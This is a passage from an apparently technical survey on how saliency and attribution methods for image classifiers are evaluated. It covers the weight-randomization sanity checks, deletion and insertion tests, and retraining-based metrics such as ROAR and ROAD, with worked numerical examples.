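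These small negative values can matter a great deal. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied language models that use SiLU, a function similar to GELU. They picked about 1% of the units in each layer, choosing ones whose pre-activations had an unusual distribution, and set their negative pre-activations to zero. This would change nothing in a ReLU network, but it sharply lowered accuracy on grammar tests in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. When they used the most ordinary units instead, they had to alter 20% to 50% of them to do the same overall damage to the models' word predictions, and grammar stayed largely intact.

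This doesn't really conflict with the pruning result, because Berisha and colleagues measured variance after GELU, so their score includes whatever negative variation gets through. The variation they found useless was the much larger part that GELU flattens. Because some negative variation does get through, one shouldn't treat negative activations in such networks as zero. Hesse and colleagues point out that with leaky ReLU or tanh, a unit could signal the presence of a feature by a negative value and its absence by a positive one. The images that activate it most would then show what the unit responds to least.

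Comparing against a baseline can also give misleading scores with GELU. In another small network from Dejl and colleagues, two inputs push a GELU unit in opposite directions. The output rises by only 0.11 from the baseline to the actual input values, but integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of −5.66 and 5.77. These add up to the correct total, yet the second input could have raised the output by at most 0.16. Their method, CAFE, limits each effect to what the activation function could produce and reports positive and negative effects separately. At its lowest sensitivity to conflict, it gives −0.05 and 0.16. They tested it on tabular data, such as medical records, not images.

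## Randomizing a trained network: the sanity checks and the replies to them

Besides ablation, one can test an attribution by keeping the image fixed and changing the network. A network's weights store what it has learned, so a heatmap that looks the same after random numbers replace the weights can't depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

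The first randomizes the weights:

1. Make a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers. Make the heatmap again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves all the others trained.

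The second randomizes the labels:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that they no longer match the pictures.
2. Train a new network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It can only do this by memorizing them, so on new images it does no better than guessing.
3. Compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, randomizing the network in 17 steps. They ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

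"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares heatmaps with four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, one of the signed importance values and one of their absolute values. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. All four measures are about 0 when a gradient map is compared with a map of random noise.

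### Results by method

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals at each ReLU on the way back, gave nearly the same maps however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, hardly changed either. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps from an Inception v4 network trained to estimate age from bone X-rays with maps from a completely random network, and the two were virtually indistinguishable.

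Guided backpropagation's maps changed when the labels were shuffled, but they still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so a reader could easily have accepted them as explanations.

Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On Inception v3, its maps, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, changed least as measured by SSIM. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves.

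With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the absolute rank correlation and SSIM also showed that the maps still resembled the originals. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The multiplication by the input explains both results. For example, three pixels with values 0, 1 and 10 and gradients (0.5, 2, −1) give the products (0, 2, −10). Unrelated gradients of (−3, −1, 0.8) give (0, −1, 8). The products have the same order by absolute value in both cases because the pixel values differ so much, but their signs come from the gradients. A heatmap drawn from absolute values therefore shows the bird regardless of what the network has learned.

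### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a trained network, so its output can't explain one. People who see the edges of a bird highlighted under the label "bird" tend to assume that the network chose the label because of those edges.

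Convolution and ReLU can produce edges without any training. Take again the filter with weights 1 and −1 on a white image with a black band, and let the score be the sum of its outputs after ReLU:

```
image                      1   1   0   0   1   1
left pixel minus right       0   1   0  −1   0
unit on?                     0   1   0   0   0
gradient for each pixel    0   1  −1   0   0   0
```

The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby units are active. In a flat region, all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes at edges, where the pattern of active units changes. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with one convolutional layer and only suggested that something similar happens in deeper networks.

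### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a stronger result for a network with random weights, one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. With enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image regardless of the class being explained, while the plain gradient returns noise.

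The reason is visible in a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0). A filter is on only if its weighted sum over the patch is positive, so the active filters all lean towards the patch. Suppose four are active:

| Filter | Weight in the layer above |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 |
| (1, 2) | −1 |
| (1, −2) | −1 |

Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals and adds up the first two filters, which gives (2, 0), or twice the patch. The gradient keeps all four signals, which cancel. With many random filters, the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise. Another class has different weights in the upper layer, so guided backpropagation would keep a different half of the active filters, but their average would still point towards the patch.

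Small filters make this recovery easy. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. They also explain why the deconvolutional network needs max-pooling to produce clear images. Pooling sends each signal back to the position of the maximum, where the unit was almost certainly active, so it has largely the same effect as guided backpropagation's second condition.

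The proof extends to deeper random networks but not directly to trained ones. But when Nie and colleagues tested a trained VGG-16 on a picture of a tabby cat, they found that guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps for the top class and for randomly chosen classes, while the gradient maps differed greatly.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity in many other methods that modify the backward pass, including several versions of LRP. Their theory covers a version that passes back only positive contributions, known as the z⁺-rule. Going back through a layer then means multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches one that sends every starting signal in the same direction. Here is a two-unit example with four identical layers:

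```
A = | 2  1 |      A⁴ = | 41  40 |
    | 1  2 |           | 40  41 |
```

Signals for two classes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reach the bottom of the network as (41, 40) and (40, 41). After rescaling, the two heatmaps would look identical. On VGG-16, the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

Of the modified methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. Its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and it failed too when they removed this interaction. ε-LRP also avoids the problem, because in these networks it is essentially gradient times input. Their theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, so they rely on Nie and colleagues for that method. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single explanation for both cases, based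 on how closely the signals passed back align with the input.

### Signs and tasks

In the first reply, in 2018, Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that integrated gradients passes the weight test if one compares signed values, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The signed correlations in the original paper agree with this. The remaining problem is that many published heatmaps leave out the signs.

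Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the tasks used in the sanity checks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the weights. ImageNet pictures often have the same weakness because they show one large object near the centre.

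They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, half of the MNIST images were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones. Guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and a random one. In another, some digits had a rectangle or a circle beside them. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, each with 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the object that each network had learned to identify.

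The third task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso, while those from a random ResNet-18 highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients also passed all these tests, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer them to guided backpropagation based on the sanity checks.

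This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. A trained network can switch off the units that respond to the baboon, and guided backpropagation sends nothing back through inactive units. But the comparisons are by eye, on a few examples, and they don't overturn the original finding. For an ordinary ImageNet network and a photograph of one bird, the guided backpropagation map still doesn't show whether the network has learned anything.

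### Noise scores best

Binder and colleagues started from two tests that ranked attribution methods differently. In the first, they randomized layers of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 from the top and measured SSIM over 1,000 ImageNet images. Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients did better than guided backpropagation. In the second, they used the heatmaps to choose 30 regions of each image, replaced them with blurred patches in order of importance, starting with the most important, and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the three gradient methods.

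They give two reasons why the weight test might be at fault. One is the similarity measure. For matching patches of two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

```
( 2·cov(A, B) + C ) / ( var(A) + var(B) + C )
```

where C is a small constant. If the patches are identical, the factor is 1. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and only C is left on top, so the factor is close to 0. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get practically the best possible score, without looking at the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their good result may come from the noise and not from sensitivity to the weights.

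The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the computation in place. Activations after ReLU are never negative, and those that are zero contribute nothing to the next layer, whatever the weights are. Large activations still contribute a lot, since random weights change the sign of their contributions but are unlikely to make them small.

Binder and colleagues put a number on this. Suppose that every activation in one group is at least K times as large as every activation in another, and that the next layer's weights are random with a mean of zero. The probability that the small activations together contribute more than the large ones to an active unit is at most

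```
P = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( K / γ ),   γ = √( number of small / number of large )
```

For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. The regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore probably still dominate the output, and a faithful heatmap should still highlight them. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the upper weights are. In VGG-16 with random weights above layer 12, LRP maps from five random draws still showed the outline of a fish and marked the lake as unimportant.

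Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones because most of the signal bypassed that layer.

The second argument explains similar maps only while some layers remain trained. It can't explain the bone X-ray, where every weight was random and the guided backpropagation map still looked the same. Nie and colleagues' image recovery explains that case. The occlusion test may favour guided backpropagation, because blurring removes the edges and texture that this method highlights. Binder and colleagues themselves call occlusion an imperfect criterion, because it uses implausible images and its results depend on how one alters them. They accept the weight test as a yes-or-no check on whether a map depends on the weights,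 but not as a way to rank methods.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove these faults. They first tested the order in which layers are randomized. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, randomizing either the top or the bottom layer alone reduced accuracy to chance, but the heatmaps changed more when randomization started at the bottom. This included the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule, which had seemed almost unaffected in the original order.

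Their Smooth test reduces noise by averaging the heatmaps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomized networks. As expected, gradient methods did worse once the noise was averaged out, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The SSIM gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to account for a small part of the original differences.

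Their Efficient test compares only the trained network and a completely random one, and it doesn't measure similarity at all. It sorts the importance values of each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i:

```
ξ = − Σ_i p_i · log(p_i)
score = ( ξ_random − ξ_trained ) / ξ_trained
```

The entropy is low if most pixels have about the same value and high if the values are spread out. For example, if 90% of the pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, ξ is 0.33. If the random network's map has its pixels spread evenly over four bins, ξ is 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. The idea is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so a faithful map should become more disordered.

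This changed the ranking considerably. Guided backpropagation moved above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original recommendation. No method was best on every network and dataset. Random attributions, which Hedström and colleagues included as a control, ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings ε-LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. Averaged over 16 combinations of task and methods, the original test scores 0.61, and the Smooth and Efficient tests score slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.65. The Efficient test misses changes in position, because entropy ignores where the values are. If randomization moved every bright pixel without changing the values, the map would be completely different, but the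 test would give a score of 0.

Every method they tested changed at least somewhat, so in their view all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test.

### Recent use

Researchers still run the weight randomization test, usually as one check among several. Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 to test their split-network methods, and they describe the test as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes layers cumulatively from the top, cumulatively from the bottom, and one at a time. In both cumulative orders, its maps lost their structure after the first layer was randomized. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies the test to five methods on ResNet-50 and adds a check that shuffles the image's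 pixels instead of randomizing the weights.

The result of a randomization check can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), on a transformer for medical images, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the model's built-in heatmaps before and after full randomization. By that measure, the maps hardly depend on the weights. But the overlap between the top 10% of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with only positive values. For instance, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine of 0.99 although their order is reversed. RISE also had a cosine near 1, although its ranking and top patches changed.

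### Shifted inputs and tiny changes

Other invariance tests change the input. In 2017, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed adding a constant to every image and adjusting the network's first layer to cancel it. The adjusted network gives the same output for each shifted image as the original network gave for the unshifted one, so they argued that the attributions should also stay the same.

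A network with one input shows which methods pass. Let f(x) = 2x. If we add 10 to the input, the network g(x) = 2x − 20 gives the same output as f did on the original input. For example, f(3) and g(13) are both 6.

| Method | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted too | 6 | 6 |

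The gradient passes the test, and integrated gradients passes if the baseline moves with the data. An input of zero represents a different image in the second network, so a zero baseline compares the input with a different reference. The test therefore seems to expose a poorly chosen or unstated baseline more than a fault in integrated gradients. Gradient times input can't avoid the problem, because it has no adjustable baseline.

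Also in 2017, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for tiny changes to an image that greatly alter the heatmap without changing the predicted class. Later work turned such attacks into measures of robustness, which compare the heatmaps of nearly identical images by distance, rank correlation or the overlap of their highest-scoring pixels.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that these measures often detect a weakness of the network instead. The network may process two images differently even if they look the same to a person. In one example, adding uniform noise of at most 0.05 to an image made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. If the network's computation changes that easily, a faithful heatmap should change too.

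They propose comparing heatmaps only between nearby images that get nearly the same class score. For each image, they train a small generative network to produce such neighbours, then average the distance between the heatmaps. They tested this on well-trained and poorly trained versions of the same networks. The CIFAR-10 versions, for example, had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the poor one, whereas their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both.

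The criticism of the older measures is convincing, but the replacement has a similar gap, because a network can give two inputs the same score for different reasons. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the correct attributions are opposite. A ranking of methods that stays the same across networks is also weak evidence. The measure uses the raw distance between attributions, so methods that produce larger numbers could be rated less robust on any network.

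Robustness can also conflict with faithfulness, since a heatmap that never changed would be perfectly robust. Kiourti and colleagues compared their robustness results with fidelity, the correlation between the total importance of a random set of features and the change in the class score after removing that set. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were among the less robust methods and had higher fidelity.

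## Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

Randomizing a network's weights can show that a heatmap depends on them, but not that the bright pixels mattered for the prediction. The deletion test examines this second question by removing pixels in the heatmap's order of importance and measuring how fast the class score falls.

### From pixel flipping to the area under a curve

Bach and colleagues first ran the test on black-and-white digits, flipping pixels from one colour to the other to check their relevance maps. A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite value, so *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) replaced regions with random noise, starting with the most important.

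They wanted a more objective test than judging maps by eye. One of their examples is a handwritten 3. A map that covers the whole digit doesn't explain why the network chose 3 over 8 or 9, even though it looks sensible. A better map marks the horizontal bar and the gap on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. On three sets of photographs, LRP did better in the deletion test than the plain gradient and the deconvolutional network. All five researchers had helped develop LRP.

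The usual summary of the test is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed. Suppose a picture has four equal regions, and two heatmaps rank them in opposite orders:

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 (A, B, C, D) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Map 2 (D, C, B, A) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each step covers a quarter of the picture, and its area is a quarter of the average of its two endpoints:

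```
Map 1:  0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.325
Map 2:  0.25 × (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.25) = 0.65
```

A small area is good, so map 1 wins.

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, added the insertion test, which starts from an empty or blurred picture and puts the most important pixels back first. In this test, a larger area under the probability curve is better. For map 1 the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which are map 2's deletion values in reverse. Putting back A and B produces the same picture as removing D and C if both tests use the same filling. In practice the fillings often differ, because the standard choice is zeros for deletion and blur for insertion.

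Deletion measures whether the network needs the top-ranked pixels, and insertion measures whether they are enough. Some studies subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which would be 0.325 for map 1.

### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar picture?

As with occlusion, the score may fall because evidence for the class is missing or because the altered picture is unlike the training data.

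Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original drop came from the pictures being unfamiliar to the network.

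They also built a data set with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quite quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

Removing fewer pixels reduces the problem, so *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) follows Samek and colleagues in removing at most 15% of pixels.

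### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned the comparison into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a ResNet-50 and make a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the most important 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
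4. Repeat this with five networks, and then with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

If the heatmaps found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 estimators on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). The experiments, including a reverse test that keeps the important pixels, required 540 altered data sets and 2,700 training runs.

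Two of the estimators are variants of SmoothGrad. Squared SmoothGrad squares the values from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If there are two copies and a pixel's gradient is 3 on one and −3 on the other, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and the other two give it 9.

These are the accuracies, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower is better for the attribution method.

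| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad of integrated gradients | 14.9 | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad of gradients | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
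| VarGrad of gradients | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't improve the gradient's results. With 90% of the pixels removed by its ranking, the new networks still reached 65.0% accuracy on Birdsnap and 83.1% on Food 101, almost as high as with complete pictures. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than random removal on all three data sets.

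Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse than random at every share of pixels removed. In their full results, however, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three data sets when only 10% of pixels were removed (58.5% against 60.1% on Birdsnap, for example).

The results are quite different in the reverse test, where integrated gradients does better than squared SmoothGrad. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels on Birdsnap, the new networks reached 62.6% accuracy with integrated gradients, 55.3% with squared SmoothGrad of gradients and 37.2% with random pixels. Hooker and colleagues consider this test less informative because the methods' results are closer together.

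The sign of the attributions is probably part of the explanation. Integrated gradients ranks pixels from most positive to most negative, so removing the top 90% leaves the pixels that counted most strongly against the class, which are also informative. Squaring moves these pixels to the top of the ranking, and squaring alone made the basic methods slightly better than random. The sign doesn't account for the much larger gain from squaring and averaging together, which Hooker and colleagues leave unexplained.

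They didn't test Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) did, on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM was among the best of the eight methods tested, and integrated gradients again did poorly. Even this small version took 120 training runs, and the researchers considered ImageNet infeasible.

### What retraining changes

An attribution describes the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained ones. Hooker and colleagues argue that the result is still meaningful because, if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose two parts of every picture carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful heatmap marks the first part, but once that part is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second. Accuracy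 doesn't drop, so the heatmap fails the test. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which ones a given model uses.

Hooker and colleagues reply that redundancy should cause a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy is gone, which is why they test deleting several different fractions of the pixels. That works when there are a few exact copies, but in photographs almost every pixel is redundant. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89. Deleting scattered pixels leaves near-copies beside each one, whereas deleting a solid region removes the copies as well. This may be why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects.

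*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. This is a problem because blurring a finished heatmap can't add information about the network.

The holes can also reveal the class. For example, if a network reports whether an object is on the left or the right, a good heatmap marks the object, and deleting the marked pixels leaves a grey patch on the same side. A new network trained on these images can infer the side from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

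Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images showing only which pixels an attribution method had chosen. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

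They express the leak in terms of mutual information, written I. For class C, mask M and altered picture x′,

```
I(x′; C)  =  I(C; x′ | M)  +  I(C; M)  −  I(C; M | x′)
outcome      pixel values     mask         correction
```

The test is meant to measure the first term on the right. The second is the information the mask gives about the class, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who already had the altered picture. If every removed pixel has the same grey value, the mask is visible in the picture, so the third term is zero and the whole of the second counts towards the outcome.

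### ROAD: filling the holes so that they don't show

Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes with values that are hard to recognize as fillings. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are both missing, their equations have to be solved together. For example, suppose that two adjacent pixels x and y are missing and all their other neighbours have the value 6:

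```
x = y/6 + 5
y = x/6 + 5      →   x = y = 6
```

They then add a little random noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages. A small network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no errors when the fill was a single fixed colour, and many more when it was these noisy averages.

They applied eight attribution methods to CIFAR-10 and compared the rankings that different versions of the test gave. These are the rank correlations:

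| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of methods depended on the order of removal. With the new filling, it depended much less on the order, and retraining barely changed it. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

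The new filling also reversed some conclusions. When the most important pixels were deleted first, ordinary SmoothGrad moved from worst to best among four versions of integrated gradients, VarGrad fell from second to fourth, and squared SmoothGrad stayed third. Hooker and colleagues had found nearly the opposite order on their larger data sets.

Agreement between versions of a test is good evidence that the earlier conflict was an artifact, but the versions could still share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD also gives blurry maps better scores.

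### One fine-tuned network for every method

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach. It trains a copy of the network a little further on pictures with random pixels missing, up to a fixed share β. This training uses no heatmaps and happens only once, and the same copy serves for every attribution method. Because the training masks are random, the copy can't learn from them to link the shape of a hole with a class.

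The test then removes a random part of the top-ranked pixels rather than all of them, and never more than a fraction β of the picture, which keeps the damage within the range the copy was trained on. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, β is 10%, and the test normally removes half of the top-ranked pixels. For the top 1,000 pixels it removes 500. For the top 4,000 it removes 1,000, because 2,000 would exceed the limit.

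To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues replaced growing shares of one heatmap with noise, from none to all, which gave six versions that should rank from best to worst. The table shows how the metric's rankings correlated with this order for ResNets when important pixels were removed. A value of −1 means the metric recovered the order perfectly, and 1 means it reversed the order.

| Data set and heatmap | Plain deletion | ROAR | Random removal only | F-Fidelity |
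|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the noisiest Grad-CAM heatmaps first on CIFAR-100, which is hard to defend. F-Fidelity did best, but random removal without fine-tuning matched it in three of the four cases, so fine-tuning made a visible difference only in the second row. This check is also easier than comparing attribution methods. A metric that detects noise in a Grad-CAM map may still not show whether Grad-CAM or integrated gradients is more faithful. Although fine-tuning changes the network less than training from scratch, the fine-tuned copy is still not the network that produced the heatmap.

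Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, avoid that mismatch. They include randomly masked pictures in the original training, then both explain and test the resulting network. Their score is the area between two curves, one from removing the least important pixels first and one from removing the most important first. These are results for ResNet-50 on Food 101, where a larger area is better:

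| Attribution | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Squared SmoothGrad had the largest area with ordinary training, but with masked training its area was less than half that of signed integrated gradients. The signed methods gained from masked training because they rank evidence against the class last. When the test removed those pixels first, the mask-trained network's class score rose, as it should. The ordinary network's score fell from the start, probably because the damage to the picture outweighed the benefit of removing that evidence. Squared SmoothGrad can't separate evidence against the class from evidence for it because squaring discards the sign.

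This is a strong argument against taking ROAR's ranking at face value. Training with masks lowers accuracy modestly, from 83.5% to 81.5%, but the approach only applies to networks trained this way. For an existing network, one would have to assume that a heatmap method that works on the mask-trained version also works on the original.

### Metrics that disagree

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on eight image data sets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified pictures from each. Their metrics included deletion, insertion, the removal of whole segments, and the number of pixels one has to remove before the predicted class changes. Most metrics correlated only weakly with one another, which extended an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues (2020).

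Changing the filling within one metric mattered less. For deletion on ImageNet, the correlations between a constant colour, blur and random values ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. For insertion, the constant colour and blur had a correlation of 0.89, but random values had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.60 with them. Gevaert and colleagues calculated these correlations separately for each method and then averaged them, so they show whether two metrics give high scores to the same pictures rather than whether they rank the methods in the same order. This may be why removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first looked largely redundant in their study, whereas Rong and colleagues found that the two orders gave unrelated rankings of methods.

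The best method also depended on the data. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet pictures by most metrics. On the handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most pictures, and it takes less computation. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that developers should compare the methods on their own data with a statistical test, because rankings also vary a lot from picture to picture.

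Some of the disagreement would remain even if unfamiliar pictures were not a problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, evaluate a set of features R. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only R is kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when R is removed, so higher is better.

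A function with three inputs, all equal to 1, is enough to make these two conflict:

```
s = 0.6 · max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 · x₃
```

| Chosen feature | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Score without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two criteria rank x₁ and x₃ differently, though neither is wrong. Sufficiency ranks x₁ higher because x₁ can produce the larger part of the score alone, while comprehensiveness ranks x₃ higher because x₂ can replace x₁ but nothing can replace x₃.

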